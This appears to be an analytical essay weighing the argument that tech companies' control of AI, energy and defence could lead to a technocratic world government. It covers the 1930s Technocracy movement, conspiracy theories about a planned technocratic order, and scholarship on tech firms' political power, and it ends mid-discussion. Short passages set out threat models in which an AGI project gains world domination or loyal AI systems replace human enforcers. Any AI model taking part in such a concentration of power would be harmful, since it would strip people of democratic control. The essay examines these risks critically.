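# Corporate concentration in AI, defence and energy, and the argument that it could lead to a technocratic world government

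## What the argument claims, and the words it uses

A few technology companies own much of the computing power behind artificial intelligence (AI), buy electricity on the scale of utilities, and supply armed forces with software, satellites and drones. Some writers argue that this combination could lead to a world government run by the companies' owners or technical experts. States would depend on the companies so heavily that they could no longer refuse the companies anything important. The companies' decisions would then bind everyone in practice, and no election, court or rival could undo the arrangement.

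People who take the possibility of a technocratic world government seriously disagree about whether it would arise gradually or suddenly. An opinion essay on the news site Common Dreams describes a gradual build-up, in which companies and governments, often working together, add one technological intrusion after another until they amount to a "semi-invisible overlay of technocratic governance" with nobody at its centre. Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a sudden route. The first project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, might pull so far ahead that it ends up governing the world, under a single board, without anyone having planned it.

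Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. A few companies control AI, energy and defence technology.
2. That control becomes political authority.
3. The authority extends over the whole world.
4. Technical experts or company owners exercise it.
5. Nobody can remove or correct them.

Each step in the argument needs its own evidence. A company can dominate its market and still obey every regulator. Political authority usually stops at a country's border, and dictators have made themselves very hard to remove without ruling any other country. If one body did come to rule the whole world, it might be a government rather than a company.

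Writers often overlook these gaps. The Common Dreams essay, for instance, repeats a 2021 comparison in which Apple, then valued at $2.2 trillion, was "richer than 96% of the world", and concludes that the largest technology companies are now more powerful than most countries. The comparison sets Apple's market value, the total price of its shares, against countries' gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what they produce in a year. Companies look smaller when income is compared with income. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP and no country earns more than a quarter. Even a fair comparison of wealth would support only step 1, because it would not show whether Apple can make a government do anything.

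80,000 Hours ranks AI-driven concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems, which gives some reason to take its caution about the later steps seriously. It points out that no single institution, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions today, so someone who seized control of one might still be far from controlling the rest.

### Compute, frontier models and technocracy

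*Compute* is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so it can lose the label within months as better ones appear. Training one takes a great deal of compute, so people who worry about control of AI look first at who owns the chips. Stead and Hobbs write in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of global AI compute. Step 1 also covers energy and defence. Companies own the chips, but in these two sectors they are mostly customers for electricity and suppliers to armies.

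*Technocracy* is rule by people chosen for their technical expertise rather than elected. The word comes from the Greek for "skill" and "power", and the engineer William H. Smyth is usually credited with its modern meaning, which he set out in a series of articles in 1919. With a capital T, it refers to a North American movement of the 1930s. People also use the word in a weaker sense, for democracies that hand particular decisions to specialists. For example, unelected central bankers set interest rates, but within a remit that elected politicians gave them and could take back. Step 4 requires the stronger sense, in which experts choose the goals as well as the means.

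Step 4 also groups two kinds of ruler together. An engineer who governs because of technical expertise is a technocrat, while an investor who governs because of wealth is a plutocrat. Some company founders could claim to be both, which may be why writers on this subject switch between the two words. A technocrat can claim to make better decisions, and critics can check whether the decisions were better, but ownership gives other people no such reason to obey.

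### Market power, coercive power and political authority

Stead and Hobbs, who write the newsletter Governing Transformative AI, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it wants, even when others resist. They adapt this definition from the sociologist Max Weber. It is deliberately wide and covers at least three things that the argument has to distinguish.

*Market power* is the ability to charge more than a competitive market would allow. The US Department of Justice gives the example of a dry cleaner that has a trivial amount of market power because the next-closest cleaner is some distance away. *Monopoly power* is a stronger form, the ability to control prices or shut out competitors. A monopolist's customers pay too much or go without, but they are not obliged to buy.

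*Coercive power* is the ability to make others comply by using or threatening force. Forethought gives the example of a government that sees a company becoming extremely powerful and takes control of it, or threatens to. Even if the company had more ready cash than the government, it would have no police force.

*Political authority* is the standing to give orders that people have a duty to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) uses the example of a speed limit. When a legitimate authority sets the limit at 55 miles per hour, drivers acquire a duty to keep to it and a duty not to obstruct its enforcement. They need not agree that 55 is the best number, because their reason to comply comes from who set the limit.

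Most political philosophers distinguish this right to rule from actually ruling. A state is a *de facto* authority when it keeps public order and people generally obey it because many of them, or at least important groups such as its officials, believe it has the right to command. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* describes a widely held view that a state can be a *de facto* authority without being legitimate.

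This makes step 2 harder than it looks. Suppose a ministry runs its records on one company's servers. If the company raises its price and the ministry has to pay, that is market power. If the company threatens to switch the servers off unless parliament drops a bill, that is much closer to coercion, even though the company has no soldiers. Stead and Hobbs warn of this sort of case when they say that whoever controls indispensable AI infrastructure could dictate terms and resist regulation. But citizens would not think the company entitled to make their laws. It would be steering the people who are entitled to make them, which is usually called *state capture*, meaning private control of government decisions that the public is supposed to control. State capture is probably the most realistic reading of step 2, and the state would still exist under it.

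AI might weaken the link between authority and belief. Heads of state have always needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse or stage a coup. Company leaders have similarly depended on boards and senior executives. Stead and Hobbs suggest that a leader with loyal AI systems might need far fewer such people. If hardly anyone believed in that leader's right to rule, philosophers could reasonably decline to call the result authority, even de facto authority. People would still have to obey, so a version of the argument that relies on automated force could hold even if nobody accepted a company's right to rule.

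### World government by treaty, world government in practice, and influence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes world government as all of humankind united under one common political authority. Step 3 is easier to test with a slightly more precise definition, in which a world government is a single authority whose decisions bind the whole world and which no state can successfully defy.

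Modern supporters of the idea have generally wanted states to create such a body by agreement, which is not how anyone expects a technology company to gain such powers. In 1946 Albert Einstein called for a constitution approved by governments and nations, under which a world government would settle disputes by judicial decision and hold all offensive weapons. Richard Falk, an international lawyer who thought the world could be governed humanely without a world state, listed the minimum that a world state would need: compulsory third-party settlement of disputes under law, complete disarmament of states and regions, a global legislature with the means to enforce its laws, and some form of central leadership.

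The argument therefore depends on a *de facto world government*, an actor that holds such authority in practice although no treaty or law grants it. Forethought gives the clearest account of one. The governing board of the first project to build artificial general intelligence would have the final say over how the project's AI systems behave. If those systems then improved themselves fast enough, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. Other governments might survive, but only because the project let them. Forethought treats this as speculative. It considers a private company less likely to reach that position than a government or a group of governments, because the company's home government starts with far more force and can watch what the company does.

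Influence across many countries is much more common than world government. The political scientist Anne-Marie Slaughter uses the term *global governance* for regulators, judges and officials who cooperate across borders without any power to coerce. A large technology company has similar reach, since one change to a product can affect users in dozens of countries on the same day. Whether such influence amounts to government depends on what happens to a state that refuses to comply. If the state can ban the product and carry on despite the inconvenience, the company is not its government.

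Some scholars think a world government already exists in an early form, though the power they describe falls somewhere between influence and rule. The legal scholar B.S. Chimni argued in 2004 that international economic, social and political institutions had become a "nascent global state" serving transnational capital and powerful states at the expense of the third world. A few years earlier, Craig Murphy, a scholar of international relations, had worried that globalisation would bring "the anti-democratic government of 'expertise'". The fear behind step 4 is therefore older than the current AI companies. Chimni describes a real loss of choice for weak states, but not an authority that the United States or China would be unable to defy, and he counts powerful states among the beneficiaries.

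### Extreme AI-driven power concentration

Researchers who study these risks increasingly write about concentration of power instead of "world government". Stead and Hobbs define *extreme AI-driven power concentration* as a scenario in which AI gives one actor, or a small group, enough economic, political, military or ideological power to severely disempower most people. The disempowerment must also become part of the structure of society, in a self-reinforcing order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". The definition therefore excludes a dictatorship that owed nothing to AI and an AI monopoly that a court could still break up.

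The definition covers the last of the five steps best. Stead and Hobbs list several ways a ruler might become impossible to remove. For example, automation could take away the leverage people now have as workers and soldiers, and a lead in AI could compound until no rival could catch up. Societies might also become unable to do without AI systems.

The definition only partly matches step 1, because the actor could as easily be a president as a company, and energy plays no role. It also only partly covers step 2, because it includes purely economic disempowerment, in which nobody claims any authority, as well as political disempowerment. On step 3, Stead and Hobbs write of global disempowerment, but the definition requires only a majority of people to be disempowered, and the small group of actors could be several rulers who each hold a separate part of the world. Step 4 is missing, because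 the definition applies to generals as well as engineers. Someone could therefore regard extreme concentration as a serious danger and still think a technocratic world government very unlikely.

### The warnings of Eisenhower and Biden

Two American presidents used their farewell addresses to warn about concentrated power, in terms now used throughout this debate. Dwight Eisenhower gave his on 17 January 1961 (the full text is in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*). Until the Second World War, he said, the United States had no permanent arms industry. By 1961 three and a half million people worked directly in the defence establishment, and military security cost more each year than the net income of all American corporations. Eisenhower accepted that the country needed this, but warned that government should guard against "unwarranted influence,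 whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex".

The phrase "scientific-technological elite" comes from a separate passage about research, which had grown expensive and increasingly dependent on federal money. Eisenhower warned that government funding might come to dominate the nation's scholars, but also of the opposite danger, that public policy might "become the captive of a scientific-technological elite". People who quote only the second half leave out his warning about the state's power over scholars. The passage began to be confused with his warning about the military-industrial complex on the night of the speech, when Eaton (1961), in *Eisenhower cautions against 'Military-Industrial Complex' in farewell address*, reported a caution against a "military-scientific industrial elite", a group that Eisenhower never mentioned.

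Both warnings were about dangers inside the American government. They support step 2 as a possibility in one country, and the remark about scientists relates to step 4. Eisenhower did not claim that arms makers or scientists already ruled, and he said nothing about their ruling the world. He hoped the world would become a confederation of equals, in which the weakest came to the table as confidently as the strongest. He also thought that "an alert and knowledgeable citizenry" could keep the defence industry under control. The introduction to Eisenhower's *Farewell Address (1961)* on Teaching American History notes that his own administration had nurtured the complex through its nuclear weapons policy.

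Joe Biden adapted Eisenhower's phrase on 15 January 2025. According to the transcript, *‘I Want to Warn the Country’* (Biden, 2025), he said that an oligarchy of extreme wealth, power and influence "is taking shape in America" and threatens democracy and basic rights. He was more tentative about technology, speaking of "the potential rise of a tech-industrial complex that could pose real dangers". The headline over the news report by Miller, Megerian and Long (2025), *Biden uses farewell address to warn an ultra-wealthy ‘oligarchy’*, described both the oligarchy and the complex as already infringing on Americans' rights.

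Biden also talked about misinformation, the decline of the press and the need for safeguards on AI. He named no company and made no claim about world government. He wanted America rather than China to lead in AI, which assumes a world of competing states. His remedies were also national, including higher taxes on billionaires, an end to hidden campaign money and a ban on share trading by members of Congress. He said Americans had broken up the robber barons' trusts more than a century earlier and needed to do the same again. His warning covers steps 1 and 2 of the argument, but he plainly did not believe step 5.

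## The case that a technocratic world order is being built on purpose

Some people who warn of a technocratic world government think a small group of financiers and technology executives is deliberately building it, following a design that dates from the 1930s. They count data centres, digital identity schemes and the data-analysis company Palantir as parts of that design. None of the argument's five steps requires anyone to intend the outcome, so the claim that there is a plan needs its own evidence.

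### The Technocracy movement of the 1930s

The economist Thorstein Veblen argued in 1919 that engineers should take over industry from businessmen, who he thought chased profit without understanding the machinery. Howard Scott, who had belonged to a short-lived research group with Veblen, revived the idea after the crash of 1929. *Technocracy 2.0*, by the historian Anton Cebalo (The Brooklyn Rail, February 2026), describes Scott as a charismatic man with few scientific credentials. M. King Hubbert, a geophysicist at Columbia University, pushed Scott to reunite the group, and by the end of 1932 its reports on industrial waste had made technocracy a national craze. In January 1933 the group split, and Scott answered his critics in a radio address so muddled that later accounts date the movement's decline from it.

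Scott's own faction, Technocracy Incorporated, carried on, and its textbook, the *Technocracy Study Course* (1934), is the best guide to what the Technocrats wanted. It lists no author, though Hubbert is usually credited with much of it. It begins with matter, energy and thermodynamics and describes the future society only in the last two of its 22 lessons.

Lesson 21, reproduced in the *2010 On Line Technocracy Study Course project* (2010), argues that machines were producing more goods with fewer hours of human work, so people paid by the hour could no longer buy what the factories could make. The Technocrats blamed the *price system*, their name for any economy that runs on money. Even if a society planned to make $200 billion worth of goods in a year and handed out exactly $200 billion to buy them, they wrote, prices might change before the year was over. People might also save some of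 the money, leaving goods unsold, and factories would then cut back. Because money can change hands, some people would also acquire other people's shares, until the most successful could buy "a controlling interest in the social mechanism itself". The Technocrats wanted to abolish money partly to prevent the kind of private power that critics now accuse technology billionaires of seeking.

### How energy accounting was meant to work

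In place of money, the Technocrats proposed to measure everything by the energy that went into producing it. Every product takes some energy to make, and a kilowatt-hour is the same quantity every year, whereas a dollar is not. The scheme had six steps:

1. The directorate decides how much energy North America can afford to use over the next two years. It plans in two-year periods because the full industrial cycle, including crops such as Cuban sugar cane, takes somewhat more than one year.
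2. It sets aside energy for shared purposes, such as roads, houses, hospitals, schools and the care of children.
3. It divides the rest equally among all adults, men and women, working or retired. If E is the total, S the shared part and N the number of adults, each adult's allowance is (E − S) / N. Lesson 21 uses 100,000 kilocalories a day as an illustration, which is about 116 kilowatt-hours.
4. Each product costs the buyer the energy that it took to make. Accountants find this by dividing the energy a factory uses over some period by the number of items it turns out.
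5. Buyers pay with *energy certificates*, personal slips that nobody else can use. The seller cancels the slip instead of passing it on, so nobody can build up a fortune, and any unspent allowance lapses after two years.
6. The cancelled certificates go to a central headquarters, which counts them daily and adjusts production to match. If people receive an allowance worth four billion tons of coal and use only three billion, the last billion stays in the ground.

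*The Energy Certificate* (Fezer, 1938) gives an example of a purchase. A man who runs blowing engines at a blast furnace has 13,090 units left. He spends 23 on a pair of size 11 shoes, so his next certificate starts at 13,067. The slip records his registration number, sex, age group, district and job, along with the style of the shoe and the minute of the sale. This tracking was deliberate, since the Technocrats listed a record of each person's consumption among the system's requirements. Some writers reasonably see the certificate as a forerunner of digital identity and traceable currency.

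Energy accounting would also have guided engineers in choosing what to make. Technocracy Inc.'s *Study Course Synoptic*, a modernised version of the closing lessons, gives the example of car tyres. A tyre that takes 100 units of energy to make and lasts 20,000 miles uses 5 units per thousand miles. A 30,000-mile tyre that takes 120 units uses 4 per thousand miles, and a 100,000-mile tyre that takes 600 uses 6, so the 30,000-mile tyre is the best one to build.

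The method works well for tyres, but it doesn't work when something other than energy is scarce. Two flats may take the same energy to build even though nearly everyone would prefer the one by the sea. The Technocrats expected abundance to make such conflicts rare. Fezer acknowledged that the certificates would not work in a society with scarcity, or in a region that depended too heavily on others for energy and resources.

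### Who would have run the Technate

The Technocrats called their proposed state a *Technate*. It would have covered North America from Panama to the Arctic, divided into numbered blocks of latitude and longitude instead of countries and provinces. Everyone who worked would have been employed in one of between 50 and 100 "Functional Sequences", such as transport, textiles and public health. The Technocrats modelled this on the engineering staff of the Bell telephone system, about 300,000 people who were appointed to their jobs. The staff used experiments to settle arguments that politicians would have put to a vote, because a circuit that violates Ohm's law will fail even if the chief engineer orders it.

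The top body, the Continental Control, would have had about 100 members: the heads of the sequences and the directors of research, foreign relations, the armed forces and a few other departments. Nobody outside the hierarchy would have had a vote at any stage in choosing or removing these leaders. When a sequence needed a new head, the officers one rank below would nominate candidates and the Continental Control would pick one. It would also choose the Continental Director from among its own members. Two-thirds of the members could overrule or dismiss the director, who would otherwise serve until retirement.

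This is technocracy in the strong sense, and the telephone comparison does not justify it. Everyone agrees that a telephone should connect calls, and engineers can test whether it does, but no experiment can settle how much of a continent's energy should go to hospitals and how much to shoes.

### What Wood, Turner and Davis believe is happening now

The movement had almost disappeared by the 1950s, but the American writer Patrick Wood argues that its programme was later revived by other means. In the late 1970s he and Antony Sutton began publishing books about the Trilateral Commission, a private forum for politicians, executives and academics from North America, Europe and Japan. On his author page, Wood still describes sustainable development as the commission's global economic programme.

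Wood's latest book, written with the commentator Courtenay Turner, is *The Final Betrayal*. According to Coherent Publishing's announcement (2025), the book traces technocracy from the 1930s to a "strategic comeback" through the Trilateral Commission in 1973, and then to a takeover of Washington under Donald Trump. Wood and Turner warn that *tokenisation*, the conversion of property rights into digital tokens, will leave citizens owning nothing, and that AI could lock society inside a "digital Gulag". Wood objects that Americans did not ask for this or vote for it.

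Iain Davis, a British journalist, makes a more detailed case in *The Technocratic Dark State* (2025). He told Corbett (2025), in *Interview 1993*, that Wood's work first got him interested in the subject. His agreement with Wood is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view independently.

Davis thinks Peter Thiel, Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, Larry Ellison and other Silicon Valley investors backed Trump to replace government with corporate rule. In his account, they took the economist Joseph Schumpeter's observation that new technologies destroy old markets and turned it into a method for breaking up states. People would then live in company-owned territories. They would sign a contract enforced by software, place their assets on a single digital ledger and use the company's currency.

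Davis calls digital identity the gateway to this system. Once an ID is linked to programmable money, which its issuer can restrict to particular uses, an official could shut someone out of ordinary life by changing a rule. *The Technocratic Dark State*, a sympathetic review of his book of the same name in the newsletter Plague on Both Houses, cites the United Nations target of "legal identity for all" by 2030 and reads "legal" as code for "digital". The target's next words are "including birth registration", which suggests a more ordinary purpose. Davis's technical worry is still reasonable, because whoever ran a compulsory ID tied to programmable money would have great power over its users, whatever its designers intended.

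The evidence about companies is more ambiguous. The first part of the *Technocratic Dark State* review describes Palantir as the private successor to Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon surveillance programme that lost its funding after a public outcry. It adds that Musk's Department of Government Efficiency was meant to open government databases to such contractors. The second part cites the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project and Apple's plan to spend as much as signs that the ruling class values data above people. Companies that only expected to sell AI services would build the same data centres, so the construction boom fits either explanation.

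### Yarvin's and Land's corporate states

Much of Davis's case rests on two writers associated with *neoreaction*, a movement that rejects democracy and wants to run states as businesses. One is the British philosopher Nick Land, whose 2012 essay gave the movement its other name, the Dark Enlightenment. The other is the American programmer Curtis Yarvin, who set out his version in 2008 under the title "Patchwork". In a passage that Davis quotes in his essay *City-States Without Limits* (2025), Yarvin proposed replacing existing governments with "a global spiderweb of tens, even hundreds, of thousands" of independent mini-countries. A joint-stock company would govern each one, whatever its residents thought.

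Land calls a state run this way a *gov-corp*. In a passage quoted in Open Forum's *The rise of “techno-fascism”*, he describes turning democratic government into tradable shares. The shareholders would appoint a chief executive, and the state's formal purpose would be to maximise their returns. A resident who disliked the service could move to another provider. Davis answers that billions of people cannot move, because they lack the money or have families they will not leave. This objection seems to deserve more attention than neoreactionaries give it.

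Land and Yarvin would put owners in charge, so their scheme is closer to plutocracy than to rule by engineers. The scheme also points towards more states. Smith and Burrows (2021), in *Software, Sovereignty and the Post-Neoliberal Politics of Exit*, describe the neoreactionary vision as a "micro-fracturing" of nation-states into gov-corps. MacDougald, in *The Darkness Before the Right*, describes the aim as dissolving the United States into competing authoritarian settlements modelled on Singapore.

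Davis replies by citing Yarvin's 2024 essay "The Orbital Authority", in which Yarvin imagined a power that controls weapons in orbit, shoots down any launch it has not approved and so "dominates, owns and controls the whole planet". The mini-countries could not fight one another under such a power. Davis concludes that the patchwork was always going to have a ruler above it.

If Yarvin meant the essay as a programme, it would describe a full world government, since no state could defy the authority. But Davis himself reads it as a metaphor for automated global governance, and elsewhere in *City-States Without Limits* he admits that neoreactionaries have not specified "(anywhere)" how a gov-corp would relate to the smaller corporate states. He fills the gap by suggesting a private body that oversees them all, so the world government in his account depends on his own reconstruction.

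### Documented links and the inferred plan

Many of the facts that Davis and Wood rely on are well documented. Thiel wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, and his venture capital firm funded Yarvin's start-up. Andreessen's 2023 manifesto borrows a phrase from Land and credits him. Palantir has extensive contracts with the American military and other agencies.

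Musk's maternal grandfather, Joshua Haldeman, led the Technocracy branch in Regina, Saskatchewan. Canadian police arrested him in 1940 after the government banned the organisation. In October 2024, Musk replied "The Mars Technocracy" to a post about founding a new kind of state on Mars.

These facts show that some extremely rich men find anti-democratic ideas attractive, and that at least one has invested in a company founded by the best-known advocate of those ideas. They fall well short of showing that the men share a plan. Venture capitalists fund many founders, and Haldeman died when Musk was two. The Mars remark is better evidence of Musk's tastes, but it is only three words long and isn't about Earth.

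The supposed plan also changes a great deal over time. The Technate was to be a self-sufficient continent with a department of foreign relations. It would have abolished money and given every adult an equal income. Cebalo notes in The Brooklyn Rail that the old hostility to capitalism has vanished among today's technology elite, and that Thiel defends monopoly as a driver of progress. The early and late versions share little more than a dislike of elections and a faith in technology, since the later one drops the original economics and territory and replaces engineers with shareholders.

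The people named as planners also want incompatible things. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, argues for merging the technology industry with the American state. The investor Balaji Srinivasan has urged Silicon Valley to leave that state and found its own territories. Musk joined Trump's government and then broke with the president. The Nerd Reich's *Elon Musk's War With White House Tests MAGA-Tech Pact* lists several more elaborate theories about the quarrel but attributes it to two volatile men with large egos. *Moldbug Sold Out*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that Trump has not implemented Yarvin's design and never will.

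### What would count against a hidden plan

Davis expects a divided world, which would otherwise seem to be strong evidence against a plan for a single authority. He argues that the planners want a "Multipolar World Order" of regional blocs as a stage on the way to central control. According to the review of *The Technocratic Dark State*, he reasons that ten regions would be easier to govern than some 200 countries, and that if the regions' digital currencies can all run on one ledger, whoever controls the ledger controls the regions. As evidence, the review cites a report that Henry Kissinger commissioned for the Rockefeller Fund in the 1950s and a 1973 Club of Rome study that split the world into ten parts. The reviewer concludes that the rivalry between the West and the BRICS countries, which include China and Russia, is staged. By that reasoning, even Pax Silica, a US-led coalition to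 secure supply chains for chips and AI, could count as progress towards world government.

Davis also sees intent in the failure of Libra, a digital currency that Facebook announced in 2019 and abandoned after regulators objected. He told Corbett that the company knew Libra would fail and launched it to force regulators to write rules for private currencies, which eventually produced the GENIUS Act, the 2025 American law on dollar-backed digital tokens. He says Meta's own published documents show that the company expected this failure. Even if they do, Facebook may have launched Libra hoping it would succeed anyway. To support Davis, the documents would have to show that Facebook wanted Libra to fail in order to get the law that followed.

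If unity, division, success and failure all confirm the plan, no event can be evidence against it. Parts of the theory are more testable. Davis's account predicts that regional payment systems will become interoperable, so blocs that kept incompatible systems for decades would be evidence against it. Members of a shared plan should also sometimes give up profits or power for one another. If the named men keep spending heavily to defeat each other's companies and candidates, that should lower confidence that a plan exists. Minutes or messages in which they agreed on a common political goal would raise it a great deal.

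The original Technocrats made riskier predictions. They said the price system would collapse by 1937, and later said before 1940. It survived, their forecasts became vaguer, and members drifted away.

Davis has answers to these objections. He would dispute the word "hidden", since Yarvin, Land and Thiel published their ideas and the United Nations publishes its targets. He takes the contradictions between the texts, and their references to decentralisation and liberty, as deception, which he calls a basic theme of his book. He also describes men like Musk as representatives of networks, which would make their personal quarrels less important.

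His best answer is that nobody had to coordinate everything. In *City-States Without Limits* he writes that the neoreactionaries have succeeded because their plans "gel with the objectives of the global oligarchy". That is plausible, and it makes the theory compatible with most of the evidence about infighting. It also makes a plan much less necessary to the explanation, because people with similar interests will often act alike without agreeing to.

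### The same history without a plot

Cebalo tells nearly the same story as Wood and Davis but leaves out the conspiracy. In his version, the belief that experts should measure and steer society appealed to people in the 1930s who lacked the technology to act on it. It appeals again now because companies collect enormous amounts of data and their owners profit from the idea. He thinks today's technology elite "may not even know of the old technocracy movement".

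He opens with a White House dinner in September 2025, at which executives competed to promise Trump the largest investment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta offered $600 billion, and a live microphone then caught him apologising to the president: "I wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with." That sounds much more like a businessman improvising to please a politician who could hurt or help him than like part of a decades-old plan.

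Cebalo overreaches in places too. He writes that technocrats can now act as if "beholden to no one", though a few pages earlier he describes them competing for Trump's approval. He also treats it as significant that Srinivasan wants his followers to wear grey, as the old Technocrats did, but anyone comparing two movements will eventually find a coincidence like this.

Other writers explain the same power through interests and institutions. *The shifting politics of Big Tech* (Walker, 2026) reviews Jacob Silverman's book *Gilded Rage*, which attributes Silicon Valley's move to the right to libertarian billionaires, culture-war grievances and ambitions for cryptocurrency. The legal scholar Cohen (2025) gives an explanation that does not depend on founders opposing democracy. She traces the power of technology oligarchs partly to inventive uses of corporate law and partly to their companies'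 infrastructure, which millions of people cannot avoid using.

Intent matters most for the choice of remedy. Davis believes that exposing the plan would do much to stop it, because once people understand it they can refuse digital IDs and pay in cash, leaving the planners with little except brute force. If Cohen and Cebalo are closer to the truth, exposing particular billionaires would achieve less, because their replacements would inherit the same companies, legal privileges and incentives.

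## The case that technology companies already govern without a mandate

Private rule could also develop without anyone planning it. A ministry moves its records to a rented cloud because renting is cheaper, a town accepts company money for its police, and a social network bans a politician under its terms of service. Each decision is legal and has an ordinary reason. Several scholars and commentators argue that together, such decisions already amount to government by unelected companies. They see no single centre of power, because the companies compete with one another. They mostly argue for step 2, that control becomes political authority, but disagree about how this happens.

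### Bremmer's technopolar order

Specialists in international relations call the world unipolar, bipolar or multipolar depending on how many great powers it has. In 2021 the political scientist Ian Bremmer, founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, added the term *technopolar* for a world in which a few large technology companies compete with states for influence. He argued that states make the law in physical space but companies have the final say in digital space. According to GZERO Media's *State of the World with Ian Bremmer*, companies set the boundaries of that space, write the algorithms that determine what happens inside it, and use their terms and conditions to decide who may enter.

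Bremmer's main example was the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* recounts that Congress and the courts were powerless to respond, while Facebook and Twitter removed Donald Trump, who was still president. PayPal, Stripe and Shopify cut him off too, and Amazon, Apple and Google banished Parler, a social network that rioters had used. No law required any of this. The companies had power over who could reach a large audience, but that falls well short of deciding who governs. Trump remained president until his term ended, and he won the presidency again four years later.

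Bremmer sorted technology companies into globalists, which want states to leave them alone; nationalists, which serve their home governments; and techno-utopians, whose founders hope to take over the state's work. He never claimed that states were finished, and he pointed out that companies' servers, staff and money are all in some country's territory and subject to its laws.

By 2025 Bremmer had changed his mind about the techno-utopians. *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* describes Musk, Thiel and Andreessen as having moved from escaping the state to capturing it, partly because AI and other new technologies cannot grow without state support. He now sees a hybrid order with two poles. In the United States a few companies and their owners shape public policy, and in China the companies serve the Communist Party. Most other countries are drawn towards one or the other. Bradford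 (2026) similarly notes in *How Technology Is Reshaping the World Order* that scholars call the companies "new governors", yet governments also treat them as assets.

The revised theory seems closer to the facts, but it gives less support to the idea of a world government. It describes something like state capture in one country and party rule in another, and neither country can command the other.

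### Charter cities, network states and company towns

The fullest scholarly treatment is *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed forum of six essays. It examines whether technology billionaires are becoming sovereigns, meaning authorities who govern others without outside interference. Maha Rafi Atal's introduction begins with land.

A *charter city* is a new town that runs under its own rules with the host state's permission. The economist Paul Romer promoted the idea around 2010 as a way for poor countries to grow. A *network state*, Balaji Srinivasan's term, would go further, with an online community acquiring land and eventually winning diplomatic recognition from existing states.

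In 2021 Nevada's governor proposed letting technology companies form their own local governments, with taxes, courts and school districts, if they bought at least 78 square miles and invested $1 billion. The idea came from a cryptocurrency millionaire, and the governor dropped it after an outcry. Praxis, a network-state company, tried to buy Greenland, but its founder reported that the Greenlanders "do not want to be bought". Smaller projects have got further. Facebook pays for part of the police force in Menlo Park, where it is based. According to documents promoting Starbase, Musk's company town around a SpaceX site in Texas, the town would appoint its own environmental regulators.

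Atal thinks technology billionaires first buy land as private property, then use their influence over the state to turn that land into territory under their own rules. Colonial companies had armies for this, but the billionaires need a government's help. They spent nearly $400 million on the 2024 US election and encouraged the Trump administration to acquire Greenland.

So far this strategy has achieved little. Public opposition stopped the Nevada scheme, Greenland was not for sale, and a Texan town has only the powers Texas allows it. Another contributor, Alina Utrata, considers the idea unoriginal. In the nineteenth century a British adventurer, James Brooke, bought the right to rule Sarawak from the Sultan of Brunei. In Utrata's view, today's companies are new in that they can capture an existing state through its computers.

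### Control of the systems that governments run on

Businesses have traditionally influenced governments by lobbying and funding campaigns, or by threatening to invest elsewhere. Both methods work only if officials give in. Utrata argues that a company that runs a state's computer systems doesn't have to persuade anyone, because it can switch those systems off, as Musk did with Starlink satellite coverage in Ukraine. In 2020 Amazon claimed to host cloud services for more than 6,000 government agencies.

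Utrata's most detailed example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Musk led in 2025. His team locked federal employees out of their email and internal systems. According to court documents, people working with DOGE could also change the Treasury code that controls payments for Medicaid, social security and tax refunds. Anyone able to edit that code could stop payments that Congress had approved, without asking Congress. This is good evidence of what control over a computer system can do, but weaker evidence about companies, because Musk got his access from the president.

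Sarah Logan describes a slower process. On one influential account, modern states gained authority by collecting taxes efficiently and spending the money on protection and public services. Technology companies weaken both parts of that arrangement. They are hard to tax, and in early 2025 Trump withdrew the United States from an international deal meant to stop them shifting profits abroad. They also increasingly run public services. Indonesia has moved its entire immigration service to Amazon's cloud, and Japan and Britain depend on American providers too. European governments have tried to build an alternative, so far without success, and some have used the attempt mainly to negotiate better terms with American providers.

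Logan also mentions Australia, where technology companies threatened to leave over a proposed law that would make them pay for news. Facebook blocked news there for about a week in 2021, and Parliament then amended the law before passing it. The episode looks more like hard bargaining than government by Facebook.

The contributors disagree about the billionaires' intent. Atal sees them as would-be kings with a vision of global order. Logan thinks they hold that vision unevenly and pursue it chaotically, and that most of their political effect is a by-product of their companies' demand for data. Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler differ from both, arguing that the American state increasingly directs the companies.

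### Muskism, or sovereignty for sale

Quinn Slobodian and Ben Tarnoff suggest that governments accept dependence, despite its dangers, because technology companies offer them self-reliance. They make this argument in their book *Muskism*, which they discuss in *Elon Musk Is Reinventing Capitalism* (Bateman, Tarnoff and Slobodian, 2026). Tarnoff defines Muskism as "the promise of sovereignty through technology". A government that buys Starlink gains the ability to communicate in a war or a remote province, but it also becomes subject to Musk's later decisions, so its attempt at self-reliance leaves it more dependent.

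They call the resulting relationship *state symbiosis*, because both sides gain. In 2009 the US Department of Energy lent Tesla nearly $500 million. Slobodian says the company would have failed without the loan. SpaceX later cut the cost of putting mass into orbit by more than 90%. Symbiosis seems a better description than simple capture, and it explains why governments keep signing contracts with these companies, because they offer a good product and the alternatives are poor.

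Slobodian's deeper worry is technocracy. Musk cuts costs by deleting steps, staff and rules, which can work well in a rocket factory. Slobodian argues that applying the same habit to a society leaves too little room for consultation and compromise, and would produce inhumane results whatever the goal. This claim is probably too sweeping, but it is the clearest argument in this group for step 4, rule by technical experts.

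### Public office and private business in one person

Erin Lockwood thinks Musk's power differs from that of his companies. While he led DOGE, which was cutting foreign aid, he still owned a business that needed licences abroad. The American ambassador to the Gambia pressed the head of its communications ministry to approve Starlink while the country faced possible aid cuts. Lesotho promised a licence in return for American goodwill, and India, Somalia and Vietnam offered similar assurances in the hope of better trade terms.

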